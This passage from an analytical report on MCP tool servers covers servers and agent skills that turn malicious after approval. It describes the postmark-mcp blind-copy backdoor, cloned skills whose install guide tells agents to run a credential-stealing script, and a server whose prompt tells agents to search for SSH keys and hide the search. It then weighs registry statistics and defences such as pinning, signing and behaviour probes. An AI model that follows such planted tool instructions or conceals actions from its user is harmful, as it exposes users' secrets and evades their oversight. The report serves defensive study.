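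Hosted tool servers also share old problems of cloud hosting, such as careless file access and overly powerful tokens. SC Media's *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (2025) reports how GitGuardian's researchers broke into Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. They submitted a server whose settings made Smithery's build system read files outside the server's own folder. One of those files contained a token that gave control of more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. Smithery fixed the flaw within two days of the report, and there is no sign that criminals used it. Firms can reduce such risks in the usual ways, by choosing vendors carefully, signing contracts with them and limiting their permissions, but a user who adds a tool server by pasting a URL may do none of this.

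The objection is weaker when the server's text reaches a model. In conventional accounting software, a developer decides in advance how the program handles each part of an invoice. If the supplier's name field contains an order to search the mailbox, the program displays the order as a name. Some programs have bugs that let data run as commands, but a developer can fix them. An agent that reads the same field may search the mailbox even without a bug. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift from attacking how code executes to attacking how a model interprets language, which code signatures and hash checks were not designed to detect.

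Through the assistant, the operator can therefore reach mail that the firm never let billing.example read.

Strict data formats solve only part of this problem. *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* (Lawrence, 2026), an audit by the server's maker, describes each tool as a database-style query that the server checks before running. This prevents a call from running arbitrary commands on the server. But Lawrence acknowledges that tool names and descriptions still steer agents, and that a misled agent can perform any operation it is permitted to use.

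Models also adapt to changes that would stop a conventional program. If billing.example began to require the supplier's correspondence with each request, ordinary accounting software would keep sending the old request and get an error. A developer would then have to write code to meet the new requirement, and might well ask why an invoice service needs the firm's emails. An agent can read the new definition and supply the emails without anyone asking why the service needs them.

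## Has it happened, and how often do tool servers change?

Attackers have published agent tools that worked properly at first and became malicious later. The two best-documented cases, an email package and a set of written instructions for agents, both put files on the user's machine. Researchers have also caught one remote server sending hostile text after a few harmless calls, but they report no victims. Changes with no sign of an attack are far more common, and several studies have counted them.

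### postmark-mcp, the email package

In September 2025, a developer known as phanpak published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. On 25 September, the security company Koi reported that every version up to 1.0.15 had done only that. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of each email to an address at giftshop.club, a domain that appeared to be another of the developer's projects.

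An agent using the package would have seen no sign of the change, because each call still sent the email and reported success. Apart from the new line, Koi found no difference between the two versions. The line was in the code behind the tool, so a hash of the tool's definition would not have changed.

Other parties confirm the main facts. Postmark says that it had never published its own MCP server on npm, and that an impostor built trust over 15 versions and then added the backdoor. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

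The postmark-mcp package was available for about two days before the hostile version appeared. The Hacker News (2025) reports that phanpak first uploaded the package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the hostile version to 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's description of a tool that users came to rely on over months.

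The fifteen harmless versions that phanpak released in two days look more like preparation than a change of heart, though he never explained himself. Koi also found that he had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and released it under the same name. Still, Koi portrays him as an engineer with a real name and a respectable record, and wonders whether money trouble or a bribe turned him.

Koi calls its estimate of the damage a guess. The only observed figure in it is 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that 20% of those were in active use, each by a different organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day going to giftshop.club.

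Even that figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. According to The Hacker News, the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Some of those downloads were of the harmless versions, and npm also counts automated downloads by mirrors and security scanners, which may fetch every new version. Koi names no organisation that lost mail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* also garbles the estimate, deriving the 300 organisations from 20% of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000.

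postmark-mcp was an installed package, which affected both the harm and the discovery. A user who stayed on version 1.0.15 was safe. Koi, which sells software that screens packages, detected the attack because its scanner could examine the new release. When Koi contacted phanpak, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but Koi had already saved the evidence. The deletion didn't protect anyone who had installed version 1.0.16, because their copies kept forwarding mail.

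If phanpak had run the same tool as a remote server, he could have copied the emails on his own machine, without adding a recipient that someone might notice in a mail log.

### The cloned skills on skills.sh

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when doing a particular kind of task. The web company Vercel runs a public catalogue of skills called skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a July 2026 attack campaign in the catalogue that mainly targeted users of an AI tool called Paperclip.

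On 2 July, an attacker with the GitHub account karli-paperclip registered a domain and an organisation whose names closely resembled Paperclip's. The attacker then copied all of Paperclip's public code, including its skills. By 5 July, the skills.sh catalogue listed the copied skills and people were installing them. At that point the copies were identical to the real ones.

On 11 July, the attacker added an installation guide to seven places in the copied code. The guide told agents to download a script from the attacker's server with certificate checks turned off, run it, and delete it. The script searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. Zenity Labs ran the skills in a contained environment and saw the script collect credentials.

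The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so someone who read only those files would have found nothing wrong. An agent opened the hostile guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide also claimed that its method was the only supported way to install the program, which steered agents away from the genuine package.

The catalogue entries kept their names when their contents changed, so the hostile version kept the harmless one's installs and ranking. On the day of the change, the skills were eighth on the catalogue's trending list. Anyone who had installed them earlier presumably kept a harmless copy until the next update, as with an npm package. But the script came from the attacker's server at each run, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the skill.

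By the start of August, the catalogue showed more than 1.7 million installs across the six skills. Zenity Labs warns that these are not separate users and says the number of victims is unknown. The total is probably inflated partly because most people installed the whole set at once and the catalogue counted them once per skill. On 11 July, the leading skill showed about 7,800 installs and the six together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Individual counters later approached 300,000, which is a more plausible figure for installations of the set. Agents may have run the script on far fewer machines.

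The same attacker published two PyPI packages that stole credentials, and defenders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The hostile skills stayed up for three weeks, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them. Automated tools have scanned PyPI packages for hostile code for years. In the skills, the attack was a short command in the installation instructions, which often contain commands that download and run something.

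Zenity Labs belongs to a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity (2026) announced a free skill-testing service alongside its research, and reported another malicious skill that had gone undetected for several months and been installed more than 250,000 times. Zenity doesn't say in the announcement whether that skill was harmless at first.

### Is there a confirmed case on a remote server?

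Published reports contain no confirmed case of a remote tool server that gained real users and then turned malicious. The closest case is a server that Pillar Security found in August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes how it worked.

The server, called productivity-suite, offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began to return different tool definitions and prompts, with instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history and to hide the search from the user. Pillar's researchers connected to the live server, sent it harmless text three times, and received the hostile prompt. The server's public source code contained the same trigger and the altered tool descriptions.

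The hostile text was in the server from the start, so the operator never had to change the code. From the client's side it was still a rug pull, because the user saw harmless definitions at approval and the server later sent harmful ones. A reviewer who connected, listed the tools and tried each of them once would have made two calls and seen nothing wrong.

The operator tried to get the server into other people's projects. On 10 August, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to the project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two asked for a listing in a directory. When Pillar reviewed the proposals, maintainers had merged none of them. Nineteen were closed and four were still open.

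Fogel reports no victim, and the operator's aim is unclear. The account published the server's source code and linked to an X profile that linked back to it, which would be careless if the aim was theft. The hostile prompt contained a Bitcoin address, but Fogel does not treat it as evidence of any payment.

Deadbugz therefore shows that someone has put a remote server with a delayed trigger on the public internet and tried to distribute it, but not that an operator has betrayed customers who depended on a service. Fogel mentions a second npm-style case, which Koi documented after postmark-mcp. In that case, a working MCP package for running commands received a hostile update, but it was also installed software.

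The tools in these cases were harmless only briefly before they changed: two days for postmark-mcp, six days for the skills and three calls for Deadbugz. None of the attackers waited for months, as one would have to at billing.example to get past a spring audit. Short delays may be enough when most checks happen at publication or installation. Attackers who wait longer may also be harder to find.

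The lack of a confirmed case on an established remote server is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Koi found the postmark-mcp backdoor by examining a released file, but a remote operator releases no such file. If billing.example copied a customer's ledger, the customer would learn of it only from the operator, an insider or later misuse of the data. If it changed a bank account number, the customer would notice the missing payment but might blame a hacked mailbox, a common cause of invoice fraud. A crude attack on thousands of users would be harder to hide, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence that no attack of that kind has happened. The public record also contains no confirmed DNS or BGP hijacks of tool servers, and the known precedents are attacks on websites.

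### What OX Security's percentages measure

The figures from a larger survey could be read to mean that hostile tool servers are common. According to Infosecurity Magazine, *Plug and Pray*, a report by the security company OX, covers 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, analysed between July and October 2026. The magazine's summary gives two figures: 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where nobody else could verify the code, and 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed.

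The 82% must be a share of the components that OX had already judged malicious, since a share of all MCP servers would mean that four out of five were malicious. It probably refers to malicious MCP servers, because the magazine gives it right after other figures about MCP servers, but it could cover all four groups. The article gives neither the denominator nor the number of malicious servers OX found.

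The 67% is also ambiguous, because OX may have counted all the MCP servers in its data or only the suspicious ones. In the first case, the figure measures how common remote hosting is, and in the second, only where suspicious servers run. Kraishan's figure of 35.9% for registry records with a remote address doesn't show which group OX counted, because records are not servers and OX may have drawn on other catalogues.

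The magazine also reports that prompt injection and tool poisoning, meaning hostile instructions in a tool's definition, appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that OX had flagged, and that 16% of the flagged servers ran suspicious code during installation or import. Nobody can calculate the rates for all servers without knowing how many OX flagged.

If the 82% refers to malicious MCP servers, at most 18% of those OX detected were harmless when it first saw them and became malicious later. Pinning at approval would not help against the rest, because the client would record the hostile version as the approved one, so only a check before approval could stop them.

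The 18% may understate the share of delayed attacks. The first version OX observed may not be the first one published, so a server that became malicious in May would count as malicious from the beginning. A server like Deadbugz could also count that way, because its code contained the malicious text from the start, even though it sent clients harmless text for three calls. A server whose trigger never fired during OX's tests might not be counted as malicious at all.

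OX Security also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a platform that flags risky MCP configurations in its customers' code. That is no reason to dismiss its figures, but no one can use them to estimate risk without denominators.

### The registry census

Kraishan's census of the official MCP registry counted changes regardless of cause. Of the 21,643 servers in the August 2026 snapshot, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages to install, and remote addresses with those of the next version.

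Just over half of the 8,900 servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of these, and 40.6% had changed silently at least once, for example because the publisher rewrote the description or replaced the remote host under the same identifiers. The most common changes were these:

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
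| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Most of the silent changes were therefore new wording. The shares also leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about 17% of servers changed silently.

The 370 servers that moved to another host kept their registry names, so a user who looked up the name would have been sent to the new host. Kraishan says most of these moves are surely routine migrations and does not call them malicious. If only one of the 370 had been a takeover, a client that raised an alarm at every move would have raised 369 false alarms.

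The timing also suggests ordinary maintenance. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so at least half changed on the day they first appeared. Kraishan concludes that a user who reviews a server at installation is typically reviewing one that has already changed that same day. That holds only for users who install the server on its first day. Someone who installs it a month later reviews the corrected version. Fixes made soon after release are poor evidence about operators who gain users' trust and then make malicious changes.

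In Kraishan's code scan, servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding compared with other servers that had several versions. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both, so frequent changes may be a warning sign that anyone can check in the registry. They don't show what the publisher intends, but a weakly protected server is easier for an intruder to take over. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of scanned servers had a serious weakness, most often accepting network connections without adequate protection.

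### Why the scan found no poisoned tools

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for overt tool poisoning and found none. Given the sample size, Kraishan puts the upper limit on its prevalence at 0.027% of servers, or about one in 3,700.

That limit is probably too low. The scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, but it recovered definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it had fetched. If only those repositories count as the sample, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. Kraishan also acknowledges that the scanner's patterns would miss disguised instructions.

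The scan could not have found some of the attacks described here. None of its eight categories covers a hidden recipient like the one in postmark-mcp. The scan also covered only public source code, not running servers, so an operator who published clean code and ran something else would have passed. The result is good evidence that publishers are not filling the registry with copies of the 2025 demonstrations, but weak evidence about remote servers that change after approval.

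### Do installed clients follow a registry change?

The 370 moves affect existing users only if their clients consult the registry again. Kraishan writes that clients resolve registry names at install time, and a client that does this keeps contacting the old host after a server moves. But Kraishan also writes that a move sends an installed client's traffic to a different host, under the same name and without any notice.

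Kraishan did not test any clients, and no one has published a count of how many applications repeat the lookup. Clients that don't repeat it keep sending requests to the old address, which may be the greater risk for their users because the publisher may eventually give up the hosting or the domain.

The number of servers that changed hands could also be higher than the 370 moves, because a sale that includes the domain can leave the registry record unchanged.

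### A month in the registry

A census of version histories shows what has changed since a server first appeared, but a user deciding how often to recheck a server needs to know how much changes in a given period. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, observed the official registry 120 times over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers in that time.

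Within 30 days, 11.9% of the registry's records had changed in some way. The figure was similar in three separate 30-day periods (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). Only 3.3% of the servers' descriptions had changed. The share of changed records is higher mainly because any difference counts, including a new version number.

These shares are much lower than the 51.1% and 36.4% in Kraishan's census, but the studies don't contradict each other. Kraishan counted only servers with several versions and looked back over as much as eleven months, while Bharti counted every server present at the start of each period and looked ahead 30 days.

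Bharti also shows that the same servers kept changing, which makes it easy to overestimate the pace of change from the daily rate. On a typical day, about 1.5% of records changed. If a different 1.5% had changed each day, about 36% would have changed after a month, three times the measured share. Three-quarters of servers never changed during the study, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

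New servers changed the most. In the group that Bharti could follow from the first week to the tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days to 6.9. This agrees with the early changes in Kraishan's census and is to be expected while developers are still fixing a new product. A hostile change to an old, stable server would therefore stand out more, provided it appeared in the record.

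Bharti tested whether a reviewer with limited time should prioritise the servers that have changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Hardly any servers had earlier description changes to rank them by, and about half of all the servers that changed were too new to be ranked. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and regularly rechecking the whole catalogue.

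The panel also recorded 778 cases in which a server disappeared from the registry and later returned. An attacker might claim an abandoned name during such a gap, but would also have needed control of the GitHub account or domain behind it. Only 43 servers returned with a different record, and 12 with a different description. Bharti could not see who owned the names and does not claim that any changed owners.

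### Registry blurbs are not tool definitions

The descriptions in both registry studies are advertisements that the registry limits to 100 characters. The registry does not store the tool definitions that the model reads, which come from the running server.

The two kinds of text can change independently. Suppose the registry describes billing.example as a service that looks up supplier invoices. The operator could add the email-collecting parameter to `get_invoice`, and the registry's description would still be accurate. Bharti would count the server among the three-quarters that never changed. If the operator instead reworded the description to attract customers, Kraishan would count a silent change even though the tool had not changed.

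So none of these figures (40.6%, 11.9% and 3.3%) is a rate of attack, or even a rate of change in what models read. To measure an attack rate, somebody would have to examine the changes and establish which were hostile, and the registry contains too little information for that. Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring what the servers did by repeatedly testing live tools, but even they could not establish why a response had changed.

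### How real tool definitions change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 515 MCP servers from npm, along with 9,273 past versions, for *MCPEvol-Bench* and checked what had become of each server's original tools. In the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of those tools and removed another 22.1%, so 54.6% no longer existed in their original form.

This sample was unusually active, with an average of 18 versions per server, compared with about three in Kraishan's census. That average covers each server's whole history rather than a fixed period. The typical tool probably changes less, but the study shows that a tool definition can change a great deal over a server's life for reasons unrelated to an attack.

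The most common changes in the npm packages were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. Over time, servers gained more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions. Liu and colleagues also watched servers on the hosting platform Smithery. Operators there more often adjusted parameters, perhaps to avoid disrupting a running service.

The researchers also tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute most failures to faulty deployments after incompatible updates. Remote tools therefore stop working far more often than they become malicious, and an outage alone is no reason to suspect an attack.

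Server changes can harm the user's work even when nobody intends to deceive the agent. Liu and colleagues had a language model edit 123 servers in ways that imitated real updates, then tested 12 models on 201 tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. The agents made more mistakes in planning and reasoning. Added or modified tools caused most of the problems, while removing redundant tools made little difference.

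## Can a client detect a changed tool definition?

Pinning is one of the few defences for installed software that also works for remote servers, because the client receives every tool definition before the model does.

### Pinning, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper's client pins definitions. When she approves billing.example in March, it does the following:

1. It fetches the whole tool list. A long list arrives in pages that the client may cache separately, according to Model Context Protocol, so it has to check that it holds a current copy of each page.
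2. It puts each tool's definition into a standard form by sorting the fields alphabetically at every level and removing the spacing between them.
3. It runs the result through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a short value that changes if even one character of the input changes.
4. It stores the hash with the approval, next to the server's address and the tool's name.
5. Whenever it fetches the list again, it repeats the calculation and compares the hashes before the model reads anything.
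6. If a hash doesn't match, or a tool has no stored hash, it withholds that definition until somebody approves it.

The table shows three lists the server might send in June.

| What the server sends in June | Result of the comparison | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| The same definition with its fields in a different order | Sorting restores the order, so the hash matches | Continues without a prompt |
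| A description that also asks for recent emails with the supplier | The hash differs | Withholds the new text and asks the bookkeeper |
| The same `get_invoice`, plus a new tool called `export_contacts` | `get_invoice` matches, but the new tool has no stored hash | Keeps `get_invoice` and withholds the new tool |

A hash can't show what changed, so the client should also keep the March text so that it can show the bookkeeper both versions. While she decides, it can keep giving the model the March description if the server still accepts calls in the old form.

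The client has to block calls to the new tool and also keep its definition away from the model. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the agent followed the fact tool's description without ever calling the tool. MCP itself has no list of approved tools. Metere (2026), who wanted an agent to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers safely, objects in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a host has no way to tell which of a server's tools are allowed.

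### What the hash has to cover

The standard form prevents false alarms only if the client applies the same rules each time. Bharti ran a scanner that judged registry descriptions and stored a hash of each one with the surrounding spaces trimmed. A later check hashed the untrimmed text and wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed. A client that altered its sorting rules in an update would wrongly report every tool as changed at once.

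A client can miss an attack if it strips too much from a tool definition before hashing it. Rashidi's attack hid instructions in Unicode tag characters, which screens usually don't display. If a client removed these characters before hashing but passed the original text to the model, the hash would match and the model would still read the instructions.

A client also has to hash every field that matters. The *MCP* page of the documentation for ai-tool-guard, a programming library, describes a fingerprint made from a tool's name and schema. That fingerprint would stay the same if someone added an instruction to the tool's main description. mcpseal, a command-line tool, hashes the name, description and input schema, and blocks a call if any of them changes. But that list omits annotations, so an operator could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing the hash.

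Pinning works even if the client fetches the tool list infrequently. According to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026), most agent programs fetch the list once per session and then reuse it. A hostile definition published mid-session therefore doesn't reach the client or the model until the next session, when the client can check it. The check can fail only if the client fetches the list twice, checks one copy and gives the model the other, because the server could answer the two requests differently.

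Results from Bharti's scanner also suggest that comparing hashes works better than reviewing on a schedule. Excluding the false alarms, 747 of the scanner's 18,543 verdicts referred to descriptions that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of these had passed their expiry date, so a reviewer who waited for verdicts to expire would have missed nearly all of them. These figures come from one unreleased system and concern registry descriptions rather than tool definitions.

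### MCPoison: approval tied to a name

In 2025, the code editor Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server but tied the approval only to the name of the server's entry in a settings file. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, showed in *CVE-2025-54136* how an attacker could exploit this flaw, which they called MCPoison.

Development teams often keep a project's Cursor settings in the shared code repository. In the demonstration, the attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text. A colleague opens the project and approves the entry when prompted. The attacker then keeps the entry's name but replaces the command with one that gives them remote control of the colleague's machine. Cursor runs the new command every time the colleague opens the project, without asking for approval again.

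The attacker first needs permission to change the shared repository or a way to write files on the victim's machine, according to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The entry lists Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier as vulnerable. Charikov and colleagues demonstrated the attack themselves and describe no victims.

The researchers told Cursor's developers about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and version 1.3 fixed it on 29 July. In the researchers' tests, the new version asked for approval after any change to an entry, even an added space. That is stricter than the standard form described above, but commands in a settings file rarely change, and a misplaced space can alter what a command does.

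The MCPoison fix protects the entry in the settings file. For a remote server, that entry holds a URL, which stays the same when the operator rewrites the tool definitions. A client that has fully applied the fix could therefore still accept a new description of `get_invoice` without prompting the user.

A company's own network gateway can also miss a changed definition. Since July, every call to a remote server has carried the tool's name in a separate header. The Model Context Protocol release post recommends this because a gateway can authorise calls from the headers alone. But a gateway that allows `get_invoice` by name will still allow it after its definition changes.

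### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

A client that pins a definition can tell that it has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt and colleagues' 2025 proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), addresses this by having the provider sign each definition.

The signed definition contains the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The provider signs it with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key before showing the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or refuse to call it.

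ETDI requires the provider to give every changed definition a new version number. When the client sees a higher number, it asks the user to approve the tool again. If the content has changed but the number hasn't, the client records possible tampering and also asks for approval again. ETDI leaves it to local policy whether to accept a version older than the approved one.

ETDI can also use OAuth, the standard most sites use to let a user log in and grant an application access. An identity provider that the client trusts issues a token naming the tool, its version and its permissions. If somebody steals the tool provider's credentials, the identity provider can revoke them for all clients at once.

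The last part of ETDI is a policy engine, a program that permits or refuses each call according to written rules. A rule can depend on the tool, the data it requests, the time of day or the tools that ran before it. For example, the bookkeeper's firm could prohibit `get_invoice` from triggering a search of the mailbox. The host would have to enforce such a rule, since a hostile operator could skip any check on its own server. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a client or server could undermine the design by bypassing the engine, and they suggest certifying both.

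ETDI has had little testing. Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype based on MCP's Python development kit, but they report no attack tests, timings or user trials. They expect token checks and policy queries to slow calls down, and say that prompts for new approval need careful design and that ETDI needs broad adoption by tool providers and client developers. MCP has not adopted it. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification lists the fields of a definition, and none of them is a version number, a hash or a signature.

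### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. An attacker who has hijacked billing.example's domain and holds a valid certificate still can't sign a new definition. Neither can an intruder on the running server, if the operator keeps the signing key on another machine.

A signature does not prove that the text is harmless or that the signer is honest. If the operator of billing.example turns hostile, it can add the request for the supplier's emails to the description, raise the version number and sign the result, and the check will still succeed. A buyer who acquires the signing key with the company can do the same.

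ETDI therefore protects against a hostile operator by asking the user for approval again when a tool definition changes. A client can already do this without the operator's help by pinning a hash of the definition. The signature adds information about the source of a change. If a change is unsigned and the operator always signs, the client has a strong reason to disconnect, while a signed change needs an ordinary review.

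An old signature also stays valid after the definition changes. Suppose the operator of billing.example fixed a flaw in its April definition in May. An impostor without the signing key could resend the April definition, and the client would accept the signature unless its policy rejected older versions. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every message as well as every definition and adding protection against replayed messages. Sharif revised the proposal in August 2026, but it is still an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit.

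Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a hash of the service's interface description in the signed definition, so that a change to the service behind the tool would force a new version. This would catch an honest operator's change to the interface. But new code could copy the ledger without changing the interface, and a dishonest operator could keep declaring the old hash.

### Versioned definitions in a registry

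Someone other than the operator could keep the approved text. Kraishan recommends that the official registry store a version of every tool definition and publish the differences between versions in a form clients can read. Clients should also ask for consent again when a server's address moves to another host.

With such a registry, the bookkeeper's client could compare the `get_invoice` definition it receives with the published one. If an intruder who controlled the server but not the publisher's account changed the definition, the two would not match. The registry would also help new customers, because a client that pins the first definition it receives has no earlier one to compare it with.

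A hostile publisher could register a malicious definition as the next version, but it would have to do so publicly. A security researcher could then read the change, and customers could later prove when it was registered.

The registry's copy would have to be current. Of the 747 outdated verdicts from Bharti's scanner, 379 were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry. A client with a stale copy would flag every legitimate update as suspicious.

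### Public logs and customers who see different definitions

A remote operator can send the malicious definition to the bookkeeper and the harmless one to everyone else, including the registry's reviewers. Her client would detect the change, but if she approved it, nobody else would have a chance to object.

A public log of definitions could expose an operator who sends one client a different definition, much as certificate transparency exposes fraudulent certificates. The operator would submit each signed definition to a log that accepts additions but no deletions, and the log would return proof of the entry. The client would reject any definition without such proof. To target the bookkeeper, the operator would then have to publish the altered definition in the log, where a researcher could find two definitions of `get_invoice` with the same version number.

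The log should record each tool separately. The MCP specification allows a server to send different tool lists to users with different permissions, for example by leaving out tools that a user may not call. Differences between whole lists are therefore normal, but permissions give an operator no reason to describe the same version of a tool differently to each user.

A log exposes a targeted definition only if someone reads the entries, and it would need to include the full text of each definition, not just a hash. The log's operator could also show different entries to different people, so independent monitors would have to compare what they see.

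The Assay project's *ADR-011* (2026) describes signing tool definitions with Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that records signatures in a public log. As of February, developers could sign and verify definitions with a key on their own machine, but Assay had not yet delivered the check against the public log.

### What clients and the MCP project do now

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes pinning somewhat easier but doesn't require it. According to its changelog, servers should list their tools in a consistent order. The stated purpose is better caching, which saves money when a model reads the same text repeatedly. The changelog contains nothing about hashing definitions or asking users for approval again.

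Two proposals would go further. SEP-1766 concerns digest (hash) pinning, and SEP-1763 would standardise interceptors, which are programs that inspect or alter messages between client and server. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for a third-party MCP security product, reports that both were open and unmerged on 1 May. The July changelog includes neither. SEP-1763, filed in November 2025, now has its own working group but is still a draft, according to the software company WorkOS.

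If servers supply the hashes, clients will have to recalculate them from the text. Otherwise a hostile operator could send a new definition with the old hash.

There is little public evidence on whether the major clients detect changed tool definitions. Cursor checks its settings entries, but neither the account by Charikov and colleagues nor the Cursor forum thread *MCP* describes it comparing tool definitions with approved ones. The thread is about Cursor ignoring change notices. One reply links to a similar report about Anthropic's Claude Code and blames the specification, which has no explicit instruction for clients to fetch the tool list after a notice.

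For now, a firm that wants pinning will probably have to add it. Tools such as mcpseal run between the client and its servers and save the hashes in a lock file, which a team can share along with its code.

### The cost of alerts for 200 servers

Suppose an organisation uses 200 remote servers and pins all their definitions. The number of alerts depends on how often the definitions change, which is uncertain, so the table assumes 2, 15 or 38 changes per 1,000 servers per day. These are close to Bharti's rates for registry descriptions, whole registry records and the records of servers in their first week, respectively. Live tool definitions could change more or less often. The table also assumes that each change produces one alert, which takes ten minutes to review.

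| Assumed changes per 1,000 servers per day | Alerts per day | Alerts per year | Review time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 146 | 24 hours |
| 15 | 3 | 1,095 | 183 hours |
| 38 | 7.6 | 2,774 | 462 hours |

One person could manage even the highest of these, but only if the client combines all the changes in one server's update into a single alert. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool declarations from 4,238 code repositories, an average of 16 each. At that average, the 200 servers would have more than 3,000 tools, and if the client sent a separate alert for each change, an update that reworded all of one server's descriptions could cause 16 alerts.

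The load is much greater if every user decides separately. At the middle rate, 300 employees who each use ten of the servers would see a total of 45 prompts a day instead of 3, or about one per person per week.

More decisions also mean more chances for a mistake. Each server would have 15 users on average. If each user had a 90% chance of refusing a hostile change, the chance that all 15 refused would be 21% (0.9^15). A central reviewer with the same skill would stop the change for everyone 90% of the time, but a mistake would expose all 15. MCP Hangar plans to have an administrator approve each new hash centrally.

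### How repeated prompts weaken consent

At the middle rate, if one change a year is hostile, a reviewer will see about 1,094 harmless changes for each hostile one. A reviewer who approves everything will be right more than 99.9% of the time and will finish sooner than one who reads each change. Each harmless alert gives reviewers another reason to stop reading closely, and reviewers who approve a change without reading it have hardly consented to it.

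Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue as a separate threat from rug pulls. They recommend signed definitions to counter rug pulls and software-enforced rules to counter consent fatigue. More consent prompts might help against rug pulls but make consent fatigue worse.

The operator can exploit this because it decides how often its definitions change. billing.example could make harmless changes to the description of `get_invoice` every week for two months, until the bookkeeper approved each one by habit, and then send the hostile version. It could also hide one hostile sentence in an update that rewrites the descriptions of twenty tools.

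Reviewers learn to ignore alerts from honest servers that change often. In Bharti's data, 5% of servers caused 61% of the changes. If the same were true of the 200 servers here, ten of them would each cause an alert about every five days at the middle rate, and each of the others about every five months. Reviewers would soon stop reading alerts from those ten servers, so an intruder on one of them would have the best chance of going unnoticed.

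A client can show fewer approval prompts by ignoring changes in field order, and it can make the remaining ones easier to judge by highlighting the new words. Broader exceptions are risky. Ignoring changes that affect only a description would let through the WhatsApp attack, which needed only such a change, and ignoring signed updates would let through malicious updates signed by a hostile operator.

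### When the definition stays the same

A matching hash shows only that the tool definition is the one somebody approved. Assay (2026) describes a feature that records a hash of the tool definition with each decision to allow or block a call. Its plan for the feature states that the hash does not make the tool safe or verify anything about the tool's implementation.

At billing.example, the hash of `get_invoice` would still match while the operator copied the ledger or falsified bank accounts.

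## Can a client detect changed behaviour behind the same definition?

A client cannot read the code behind `get_invoice`, but it can call the tool with an invoice number whose correct result it already knows. If a January invoice now shows a different bank account, something behind the definition has changed.

ProbeID, the system that Chen and colleagues built, turns this idea into a procedure:

1. At approval, it generates test inputs that fit the tool's schema, including extreme values and calls with and without the optional fields. It sends them to the tool and stores the answers.
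2. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of the stored inputs at random and sends them again.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and puts the rest of each answer in a standard order.
4. It scores the difference between each old and new answer from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and takes the average.
5. If the average is above a threshold, it refuses the tool.

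Sometimes several servers appear to be the same tool, for example when copycats have published the original's description in a registry. ProbeID then picks the server whose answers are closest to the stored ones. If the two closest are too similar to tell apart, it abstains and leaves the decision to the user or another program.

The score can reflect a partial difference. If an invoice has four fields (supplier, amount, due date and bank account) and only the bank account is false, the score is 0.25. ProbeID can also use a stricter rule that scores any difference as 1.

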